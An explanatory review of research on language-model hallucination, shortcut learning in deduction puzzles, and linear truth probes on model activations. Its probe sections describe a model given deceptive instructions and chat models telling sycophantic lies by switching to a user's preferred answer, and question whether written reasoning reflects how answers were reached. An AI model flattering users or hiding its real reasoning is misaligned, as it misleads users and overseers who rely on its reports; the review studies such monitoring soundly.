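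Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the stronger claim. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions it covers, such as the chemical symbol for gold or 3 + 8, and output "I don't know" to the rest. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates, but it is not useful for questions outside its range. A model that only repeats true training text also never hallucinates. Neither example contradicts the theorems, because neither matches the distribution of text from the training source.

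*Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, uses the theory of computation to argue for the claim in its title. Arguments of this kind resemble Putnam's argument about predictors. If a machine must predict whether any given program will print 0 or 1, someone can write a program that does the opposite of what the machine predicts for it.

If the machine may decline to answer, the program can be written to print 0 whenever the machine declines. The machine then gives no false answer, but it fails to answer a question that has an answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats this as the remaining trade-off. A machine can avoid hallucination by declining every question, so the difficulty is to avoid errors while guaranteeing answers to a large range of questions. This limit is real, but it has little bearing on everyday questions,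 which rarely concern programs built to defeat the system that answers them. Suzuki and colleagues titled a 2025 paper *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before answering, changes which facts are missing. Kalai and Vempala note that a database can help even if it is built entirely from the training text, since a model may fail to store some of that text. Das and Srivastava suggest treating retrievable documents as an addition to the training data. On this view, retrieval shrinks the set of unseen facts, but the model can still make claims that the documents it finds don't support. Ordinary grading also still rewards guessing when the search fails.

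In Kalai and Vempala's simplified framework, a "fact" is anything the training source can produce. Das and Srivastava give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia, which hallucinates when, and only when, it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, a correct date would be a hallucination if Wikipedia didn't include it, and a wrong date in Wikipedia would be a fact. Kalai and Vempala say that extra notation could separate truth from the source without changing their results. The Is-It-Valid bound already separates them, because it requires the source to be free of errors but allows it to omit truths. Real training text does contain errors, and a model that fits it well will reproduce some of them, so a base model's actual error rate is likely to be higher than these bounds.

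None of this gives a statistical reason for errors where a rule determines the answer. A model that has learned to compare numbers can state correct inequalities that nobody has written down. Das and Srivastava add that feedback may let a system keep innovating with fewer hallucinations. For example, a system that sends each new proof to a proof checker and discards the failures can go well beyond its training text without presenting an invalid proof as valid. But the theorems leave open whether a model trained on examples will learn the rule or a statistical shortcut, a surface feature that accompanies the right answer in familiar cases but isn't the reason for it.

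## Experiments that train models to deduce

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a rule or a shortcut by giving it puzzles that a known procedure always solves. A small puzzle of this kind has two facts, B and C, and three rules:

- If A and B, then D.
- If B, then E.
- If B and C, then F.

Forward chaining starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions are all known, adds the conclusions to the known statements, and repeats until a round adds nothing. Here the first round derives E from B, and F from B and C. D would also need A, but A is not a fact and no rule leads to it, so D is not provable. The second round adds nothing, so the procedure stops.

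The *depth* of a question is roughly the number of rounds needed to settle it. F has a depth of 1. If the puzzle also had the rule "if E and F, then G", G would have a depth of 2. Every step is a deduction, so a system that does forward chaining correctly gets every such puzzle right, including unfamiliar ones.

### High scores without the rule

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, built a large collection of these puzzles. Each has 5 to 30 statements such as "Alice is happy", up to four times as many rules, and a question with a depth of at most 6. The adjectives are arbitrary and the wording follows a fixed template, so a solver needs no outside knowledge and no language skill beyond reading the template.

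Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018 that reads the whole puzzle at once and here outputs only "true" or "false". BERT has 12 successive stages of computation, called layers. Before training anything, they set the parameters by hand so that the first layer sorted the text into facts and rules and each later layer carried out one round of forward chaining. This hand-built BERT solved every puzzle up to a depth of 10. So BERT can deduce correctly with some parameter settings, and the remaining question was whether training would find them.

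Picking puzzles uniformly at random would have produced almost only the largest ones, so Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. In the rules-first method, they picked facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements were provable. In the answers-first method, they decided which statements would be true and then picked random facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any puzzle in the collection. They generated 560,000 puzzles with each and trained BERT on most of them. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent on puzzles it had not seen.

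| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered answers-first | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

A BERT model trained on rules-first puzzles was right 95.5 per cent of the time at depth 6, but only 57.3 per cent of the time on answers-first puzzles at that depth, where guessing would score about 50. Training on both kinds seemed to fix this, but accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2 per cent when the researchers slightly altered the method for generating answers-first puzzles so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

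The laws of logic are the same whichever method generates the puzzle, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That seems right for longer proofs but is too strong for short ones, since the model trained on rules-first puzzles still got 99.3 per cent of answers-first puzzles right at depth 2. What it had learned gradually stopped working as the proofs got longer.

### Why counting the rules works

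BERT had learned, among other things, to use the number of rules in a puzzle. This helps because deduction is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a fact or a rule never makes a provable statement unprovable. If we add "if C, then A" to the small puzzle, A and D become provable, while E and F stay provable. So puzzles with more rules tend to have more provable statements. The answer was "true" for 49.9 per cent of the rules-first puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of those with 80. A model could therefore get nearly 93 per cent of the 80-rule puzzles right by counting the rules and answering "true", without using the rules' content.

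Many dataset shortcuts come from how people collected or labelled the examples, but the relation between the number of rules and the answer comes from logic itself. It will therefore appear in almost any set of deduction puzzles that nobody has deliberately balanced. Its exact form depends on how the puzzles were generated, so a model that relies on it will do worse when the generation method changes.

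To check whether BERT used this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the rules-first set in which "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. The original BERT's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5 to 88.3 per cent. A new BERT trained on the balanced set scored 68.1 per cent on answers-first puzzles at depth 6, compared with 57.3 for the original. Counting rules was therefore one of BERT's shortcuts, but it can't have been the only one, or balancing would have made more difference.

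Balancing several features at once quickly becomes impractical. Of the rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8 per cent had the answer "true". This rose to 97.5 per cent among those whose rules also had a particular average length, and to 99.1 per cent among those that had exactly 58 rules as well. Only 0.9 per cent of the answers in that last group were "false", so getting a half-and-half mixture of the same size takes at least 0.5/0.009 (about 56) times as many puzzles. A neural network could also combine features that no researcher has thought of.

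### Training that removes the shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues showed that one kind of training failed, which leaves open whether another would work. Vompa and Tammet (2026) used the same puzzles in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. They trained small models from scratch on rules-first puzzles with a depth of up to 6 and tested them on answers-first puzzles. With ordinary training, an 8-layer model that had to answer immediately was right 56.8 per cent of the time. They then made three changes.

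They paired each puzzle with a nearly identical one that had the opposite answer. In the small puzzle, we could replace "if B and C, then F" with "if A and C, then F". The number of facts, rules and conditions stays the same, but F is no longer provable. A program made changes like this, and the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.28 to 0.02.

Vompa and Tammet also changed the model's attention mask, the setting that controls which tokens can draw on which, so that every part of the puzzle could draw on every other part. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so when such a model processes a rule, it can't yet use a fact that comes later in the list.

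They called the last change a corrective objective. For each puzzle, they trained the model both to answer immediately and to write out the steps of forward chaining. The model couldn't see the written steps when it answered immediately, but both tasks used the same parameters, so learning to write out the steps could also improve its immediate answers.

With all three changes, the 8-layer model's immediate answers were right 85.7 per cent of the time on answers-first puzzles. This rose to 99.6 per cent with 32 layers and, after rounding, 100.0 per cent with 128.

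Vompa and Tammet also tested combinations of the changes on 8-layer models. On average, the corrective objective added 18.9 percentage points on the answers-first puzzles and the new mask added 8.4. The paired puzzles added 7.1, but only in models that also had the corrective objective. Without it, pairing lowered accuracy even on rules-first puzzles, by 27.5 points on average. It seems that, without worked steps, the models had been learning mostly shortcuts and had little else to learn from once pairing removed them. Extra layers didn't help without the corrective objective either. A 32-layer model scored 61.6 per cent on answers-first puzzles, and an 8-layer model scored 65.6.

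The written steps showed the model the procedure, and a critic could object to that, but worked examples do the same for a child learning long multiplication. The model still had to learn the procedure from examples and apply it to puzzles generated in a different way.

The design of a model can also make forward chaining easier to learn. Forward chaining repeats the same operation in every round, so Vompa and Tammet tried a model that runs a single layer eight times. It scored 95.9 per cent on answers-first puzzles, compared with 89.1 per cent for a comparable model with eight different layers. The repeated layer is an inductive bias that suits this problem.

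These gains shrank on proofs longer than any in training. On answers-first puzzles with a depth of 7 to 12, the 8-layer model was right 62.7 per cent of the time when it answered immediately and 87.1 per cent when it wrote out its steps first. With 128 layers the figures were 93.2 and 98.3 per cent. But on rules-first puzzles with up to 60 statements, twice the limit in training, the 128-layer model did better at these depths when it answered immediately (88.9 per cent) than when it wrote out its steps first (81.0 per cent).

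Written steps can be wrong. Vompa and Tammet sorted the mistakes in their models' written reasoning into hallucinated deductions, where the model draws a conclusion that doesn't follow, and missed deductions, where it misses one that does. Before they introduced the paired puzzles, most mistakes were hallucinated deductions.

### What a model can compute without writing

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, explains why immediate answers must fail at some point. A transformer language model has a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but only later layers can use the results. A proof in which every step depends on the one before may therefore need more layers than the model has.

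A model can work through some proofs in fewer layers than they have steps. Given the rules A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, one layer could combine neighbouring rules into A→C and C→E, and the next could combine those into A→E. Each further layer doubles the length of the chain that the model can handle, so a chain of 16 rules takes four layers. When rules have several conditions, the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially, and this method soon becomes impractical. Vompa and Tammet found signs of both this method and step-by-step reasoning in an 8-layer model. When each rule had one condition, the model's answers settled after about as many layers as doubling would take, but when each rule had three, they took about one layer per step.

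For puzzles of unlimited size, Vompa and Tammet cite a 2023 result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. No transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve all of these puzzles immediately, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is wrong. This is because the puzzles are P-complete, which means that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time can be translated into one of them. If a fixed number of parallel stages were enough for the puzzles, it would be enough for all those problems too, and most computer scientists think that some of them can't be sped up that much.

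Written reasoning avoids this limit because the model runs through all its layers again for every token it writes, and each run can use the tokens from earlier runs. A model with 8 layers that writes 100 tokens goes through its layers 100 times in sequence, so the number of sequential steps it can perform grows with the length of the text. The written steps can therefore help the model find the answer, as well as present it to a reader.

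These theorems are about what any choice of parameters could achieve, and they don't explain most of the failures in these experiments. The hand-built BERT solved puzzles at depth 6, so BERT had enough layers, but training didn't find suitable parameters. The 128-layer model also had enough layers for a 12-step proof. It had learned something that worked very well up to the length of the longest proofs in its training and less well beyond that, like a binary adder that makes mistakes on longer numbers.

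### When examples teach one step at a time

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* that a model learns to reason in steps when each step in its training examples depends only on a short stretch of text just before it.

A train journey through 20 towns illustrates why this helps. Each town has two stations, and trains run from either station in one town to either station in the next. This gives 2²⁰ possible routes, a little over a million, but only 19 × 4 = 76 links between stations. Someone who memorised whole routes would need about a million examples, whereas someone who learned the links could work out every route after seeing each link once. Nadgir and colleagues prove that if examples are random routes, the average number needed to cover a share 1 − ε of all routes is at most the number of links divided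 by ε. Covering 95 per cent of the routes here would take at most 76/0.05 = 1,520 examples on average.

The argument assumes that the next link depends only on the current station. In written reasoning, the current station corresponds to a statement of where the problem stands. To test this, Nadgir and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 50,000 solved equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some solutions listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". Others also gave the new equation after every operation, here −4(2x + 13) = −132.

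The model that wrote the new equation at each step solved 97.3 per cent of new problems. The model that wrote only the operations solved 58.7 per cent, hardly more than the 56.4 per cent solved by a model that answered without written reasoning. The operations-only model's steps were also less closely connected to its answers, since 16.6 per cent of its correct answers followed incorrect steps. This never happened with the model that wrote every equation, unless the researchers interfered with its reasoning.

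This wasn't because the better solutions were longer. In another experiment, models answered questions about where characters in a story believed an object was. A model that restated each line of the story and then described the whole situation was right 86.6 per cent of the time. One that restated each line and described only what had changed was right 43.8 per cent of the time, even though its reasoning was about three-quarters as long.

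Reasoning in steps made the equation model more fragile. The researchers sometimes replaced its next operation with a random one, which need not change the solution because a later step can undo it. When each step had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced, the model that wrote every equation solved 333 problems, compared with 473 for the model that wrote none. As we should expect from a system that deduces from the last line it wrote, the first model usually carried its miscalculations forward, and when the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, it tended to solve that equation instead.

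Nadgir and colleagues then asked whether larger models also work from recent text. They limited two open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to the original question and a sliding window of the most recent tokens. Qwen3-14B kept 75 per cent of its usual accuracy with a window of 70 tokens on school mathematics problems, 400 on competition mathematics and 900 on graduate-level science questions. Its correct solutions were usually about 1,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens long, respectively. With the same number of earlier tokens chosen at random, it kept 0, 2 and 27 per cent of its usual accuracy.

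This is good evidence that a short stretch of recent text contains most of what the model needs to continue. It is weaker evidence that the model deduces, because a Markov chain also uses only recent words and can't reason. The comparison with random tokens doesn't settle the matter either, because a random selection of words is hard to continue even for a system with no partial results to lose. The high scores on hard problems make the finding interesting, but they don't show that each step was valid.

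### Reasoning by resemblance

A model can also join two facts correctly without deducing anything. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved that training a very simplified transformer can give two things that share a property similar internal representations, and that whatever the model then learns about one carries over to the other. If the model learns that bats and birds both have wings and that birds lay eggs, it will output that bats lay eggs.

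Xu and colleagues point out that the same process can produce valid two-step inferences. Suppose the model learns that a sparrow is a bird, that a bird is a bird, and that birds lay eggs. "Sparrow" and "bird" share the property of being a bird, so the model extends egg-laying to sparrows. The conclusion about sparrows follows from the premises and the one about bats does not, but this simplified model reaches both through resemblance. The proof covers only a single simplified block, and experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with it only broadly. Still, if a model does work this way, its correct answer about sparrows would not reveal that it is wrong about bats.

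People make similar mistakes. The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are flowers" is easy to accept because its conclusion is so familiar, but it is invalid, since grass also needs water and is not a flower. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites studies going back to the 1960s in which people who could apply a logical rule to one subject failed to apply it to another. It also cites a finding that people who can state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for an odd number.

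Studdiford and Lupyan tested everyday reasoning about causes, not formal deduction. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one scenario, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the coffee isn't on the stove, and 79 per cent of people chose it. When the researchers replaced "coffee" with "stew", fewer than 1 per cent chose "colder".

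People scored 71 per cent overall. Most of the models had difficulty with the same kinds of scenario as people, but two of the strongest, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, scored much higher than people, at 87 and 90 per cent. In a second group, people who got a question wrong were likely to get it wrong again later, so they were not simply guessing. Some of these answers may not be mistakes, though, because a reader could reasonably assume that someone who turns on a stove near a stew is about to heat it.

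The researchers also examined Gemma 4 12B, the open model whose answers best matched people's. They switched off some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When they switched off the heads that responded most to irrelevant details, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, the model's answers became much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to the problem's structure had less effect. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because they match patterns. This is plausible for Gemma 4 12B, which was right only 61 per cent of the time. But the researchers couldn't look inside the strongest proprietary models, whose answers were less like people's because they avoided many of the mistakes people make.

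In another comparison, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found that models and people made opposite mistakes on 30 riddles and altered versions with the trick taken out. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 84.9 per cent of the original riddles right but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. A hundred people got 50.5 per cent of the original riddles right and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones.

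In about nine out of ten of their errors on altered riddles, the models reasoned as if there were a trick when there was none. Memorisation seems to be a large part of the reason. Given the first 40 per cent of each original riddle, some models could reproduce much of the rest, with one doing so for as many as 43 per cent of the riddles. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get that riddle right and its altered version wrong.

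This is strong evidence of a shortcut, but the comparison with people is unfair in two ways. The researchers excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew, whereas the models had probably seen most of the riddles in training. They also ran every model without extended reasoning and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, while people had as long as they liked. The results therefore describe models' quick answers and don't show how the models would do if they reasoned in writing first, as most of the strongest models now can.

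People can learn to do proofs even though content sways their reasoning, so a model's sensitivity to content doesn't show that it can't deduce. This sensitivity does make the model's answers less reliable, because a misleading resemblance can produce a false answer whether or not a person would make the same mistake.

### From small models to large ones

Small models trained from scratch are good for testing general claims because researchers know exactly what was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' BERT shows that near-perfect scores on new problems don't prove that a model deduces. Vompa and Tammet's 128-layer model is a counterexample to the idea that training on examples can only produce shortcuts. Its accuracy hardly changed when the usual correlations did, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that trained models only look up which words occur together.

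Such experiments can't show how often a frontier system deduces. Vompa and Tammet's 8-layer model had about 2 million parameters, far fewer than any leading language model, and its puzzles used 150 arbitrary symbols. The researchers also tagged each symbol as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion, so their models never had to work this out from ordinary language. A frontier model does have to, but it has also learned from a vast range of proofs, programs and arguments. That variety could make any one shortcut less useful, or it could supply many more shortcuts. The small experiments can't show which effect is larger.

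Vompa and Tammet tested the puzzles on open models with about 30 billion parameters. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on answers-first puzzles fell to about 50 per cent at depths of 2 or more. When they wrote out their steps, the best of them, Qwen3 30B, stayed above 90 per cent. These models are also well behind the most capable AI systems, which now produce long mathematical proofs that pass a proof checker. A checked proof is valid however the model found it, but most answers from AI systems don't come with a checked proof.

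The methods from the small experiments still work for those answers on models of any size. A tester who can't see the training data can generate the same kind of problem in a different way, change one detail so that the correct answer reverses, or make the proof longer. If accuracy stays high through all three changes, a shortcut is a much less likely explanation, at least for problems of that kind and length.

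## Studies of whether models represent truth internally

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit". They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and his co-authors think the term fits ChatGPT because its developers designed it to produce convincing text. They accept that it may be right more often than chance, but regard this as incidental.

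Part of the charge is about intentions. If a model has no intentions, it trivially doesn't intend to tell the truth. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* presents the reply that the charge is then a category error, because Frankfurt's idea applies only to something capable of knowledge and belief. Experiments can't settle that dispute, but they can test another claim the charge suggests, that nothing inside a model distinguishes true statements from false ones that people are just as likely to write. Lopez-Paz cites a similar view from Bottou and Schölkopf, who call language models "fiction machines" because they continue a text in whatever way its story requires.

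An internal signal would count against this claim if it separated true statements from equally plausible false ones, and did so on subjects the researchers hadn't used to find it. The evidence would be stronger if the signal also affected the model's answers.

### How a truth probe works

As a language model processes a statement, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 activations per token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score.

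To build a truth probe, researchers collect true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. They fit the probe to most of the statements and test it on the rest. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) used an 80–20 split and found that probes were most accurate in the middle layers.

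Suppose there were only two activations per statement, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The simplest probe uses the difference between the averages, (2, 0), as its weights. These weights define a direction from "false" to "true". To score a new statement with activations (2.5, 4), the probe subtracts the midpoint of the two averages, (2, 1), which leaves (0.5, 3). The score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, which is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

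Researchers then test the probe on other topics. They often report its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC near 0 means that the probe almost always scores the false statement higher.

A high AUROC doesn't show that the model uses the signal. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reproduced a truth probe that reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a model given deceptive instructions. As its title suggests, information can be readable without affecting behaviour. To test whether the model uses the signal, researchers add a multiple of the truth direction to the activations while the model is answering. If it does, true answers should become more or less probable, depending on whether the multiple is positive or negative.

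### Early probes and their critics

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched, without using labels, for a truth direction that would classify a statement and its negation oppositely. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used labelled statements and found directions that worked across topics. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that some earlier probes failed on simple negations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the resulting worry that a probe may find a feature that merely correlates with truth in its training statements.

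*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's probes with a baseline that used only the wording of the statements. Both learned from statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, and were then tested on statements about translations from Spanish. The baseline scored 0.49, while the probes scored 0.97 on models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, a result that surface wording can't explain.

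The probes did much worse when they were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, scoring 0.07 on the smaller model and 0.55 on the larger one. A "larger than" statement is true exactly when its first number is bigger, so a probe can classify these statements perfectly by detecting a bigger first number. The same probe would get every "smaller than" statement wrong, which is nearly what happened with the smaller model. Training on both kinds of statement keeps probes from confusing truth with a bigger first number.

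Whether a probe makes such mistakes also depends on which layer's activations it uses. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of that kind. But on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. They seem to have detected whether a city and a country belong together, and "not" reverses what that implies about truth. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement correctly.

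The idea that a model only registers which words go together therefore fits the early layers but not the middle layers, which combine that association with the word "not".

### Truth or familiarity

A probe might still be detecting whether a statement resembles text that people write. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by making statements look less familiar. They added typos, translated statements into French and Spanish, and changed the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also trained new probes on the altered statements, so that a poor score would reflect the model's activations and not just a probe's failure to adapt.

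On simple statements in their original form, Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC was at least 0.96 with every method tested. It fell as the model assigned the wording a lower probability, and the same happened with the other models and datasets. It fell even on questions that the model had answered correctly.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representation of truth relies on superficial resemblance to the training text. The representation does depend on familiar wording, but it doesn't follow that it measures familiarity. People can also fail to work out whether a sentence is true when it is badly garbled.

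Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested more directly whether models label claims by what is true or by what sounds true. They gave base models labelled examples that fit both rules, such as the obviously false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The researchers then asked about claims for which the two rules give different answers, such as the claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, which is true but sounds false.

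The researchers tested saved versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from many points in its training. Its answers switched back and forth between the two rules. In a related test, the example sums had the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the model had to solve a new sum instead of continuing with 4. The 32-billion-parameter version was right 81 per cent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

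Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general mechanisms compete inside the model, and that recent training data can determine which one prevails. This explanation is a hypothesis, because they measured the model's answers and not its internal truth signals. Still, the results count against the view that a model simply does or doesn't distinguish truth from plausibility, since the same model did so at some times and not at others.

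A better way to rule out surface cues is to design the test so that they don't help. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer trivia questions many times, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. Their probe had to detect whether the added word was right, meaning "True" after a correct answer or "False" after a wrong one. They used equal numbers of all four combinations of answer (correct or wrong) and added word, so neither the length or style of the answer nor the added word could help on its own.

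The new probes were small neural networks rather than linear formulas, and were trained on one collection of questions. Without further training, they had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second collection and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which asked about more obscure subjects. On Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on the original collection to 0.54 on the third, while the new probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The new probes did better in five of six such comparisons, but the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which may explain some of the gap.

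This is good evidence that the models carry some information about whether their own answers are correct, beyond what surface cues provide. The information is weak, at least in models this small. With an AUROC of 0.68, the probe ranks a wrong answer above a correct one almost a third of the time.

### True, false and neither

Most truth probes class every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third category, "neither", in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on roughly 22,700 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About 6,250 of the statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that no model could have learned whether they were true.

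The method fits three probes, each separating one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two, and turns their scores into probabilities. It also reads every token, because a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" only becomes true or false at "Latvia", and the model may not carry that information forward to the full stop.

Three common probes did moderately well on the topic they were trained on but transferred poorly to the other topics, while the new method transferred best. The common probes often confidently classified statements about invented places as true or false, and in some settings asking the model directly worked better.

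Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that "true" and "false" had separate directions rather than being opposite ends of one line. The effective rank of the two directions would be 1 if they lay on one line and 2 if they were at right angles. The average was 1.93.

The set-up may explain part of this result. Each of the two probes also has to reject "neither" statements, which can push both directions away from that group even if the true and false statements lie along one line. The result still rules out the simplest possibility, that "neither" statements lie halfway between true and false ones.

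The "neither" signal could also be a detector of strange names. A model needs to recognise its ignorance about real people and places too, which the researchers say should be tested with more natural examples. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) provides some support from known names in small models. The more facts a model could not produce, the more of the truth signal a single direction missed.

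Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then tested whether their directions affected the models' output. They shifted the activations just before the last part of a statement and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations for their "true" direction and 0.16 for the simplest kind of probe. So the "true" direction does affect the models' output, and not only by disturbing all words equally.

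### Where the probes fail

Even good probes work mainly on facts that a model can recall. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on the same task with two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on these lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the model had a usable signal, but in a different direction. Similarly, probes worked well on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but those trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

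The researchers didn't check whether the models could answer these questions. A missing signal may therefore mean that the model had not worked out the answer by the last token, or that it stored the answer in a form a linear probe can't read. The models also couldn't write out intermediate steps, and the experiments on logic puzzles showed that doing so can make a large difference.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical truths, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but none worked on what the researchers call sycophantic lying, where the AUROC was about 0.55 (0.5 is chance).

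To produce these lies, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again with an invented biography that described the user as, for example, a mathematician with a PhD who preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may sometimes have changed its assessment, in which case a good probe shouldn't detect a lie.

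That can't be the whole explanation, because a probe trained on all the kinds of data together did detect the switches. The gap also grew when developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model further for chat. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on flattery in the base version, but 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this training moved flattery away from other falsehoods in the model's representation, which could help explain why chat models flatter more.

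They also tested whether truth directions influence answers, using 1,024 factual questions and a smaller Llama model. Shifting activations along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5 per cent on average. Shifting them along the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. Both effects were small, and the shifts mostly changed the model's confidence without reversing its answers. A direction useful for monitoring many kinds of statement may therefore work poorly for making a model more truthful.

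### How firmly a model holds a belief

A probe might give two statements the same probability even though the model's belief in one would be much easier to change. Suppose a model treats "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" as equally likely, but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) call the Oslo belief less stable.

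The researchers adapted an idea from philosophy, that a belief should remain probable when combined with anything else a person doesn't reject. They defined a belief's stability as the share of the model's other non-rejected statements that leave the belief's probability above a threshold. If 880 out of 1,000 such statements do, its stability is 0.88. To estimate the probability of a belief P given a statement x, the researchers had the model process the sentence "Given x, P" and applied a probe to the activations. The threshold was the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe had classed as beliefs.

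One study measured the stability of beliefs in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three topics. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability alone typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually fragile in different models, although the correlations were modest.

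To check whether stability predicts behaviour, they paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each belief was true or false, then challenged its answer three times, as a user who disagreed might. The probability of the original answer moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic. But the typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations.

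This suggests a real but weak relationship. It is also unclear how much of it concerns beliefs, because most of the added statements have nothing to do with the belief in question. For example, the location of Riga is irrelevant to that of Oslo. A low score may be partly due to irrelevant words disturbing the activations or the probe. Stability also isn't always desirable, since, as Dies and colleagues note, a false belief that survives all counter-evidence would be perfectly stable.

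### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Probes require access to a model's activations, which the public doesn't have for proprietary systems. Written reasoning is easier to inspect, but it is useful as evidence only if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

A model's written working sometimes influences its answer. When Nadgir and colleagues inserted an equation into their small model's working, the model went on to solve it. But a model could also recall an answer and then write a derivation that had no influence on it, and the text would look the same.

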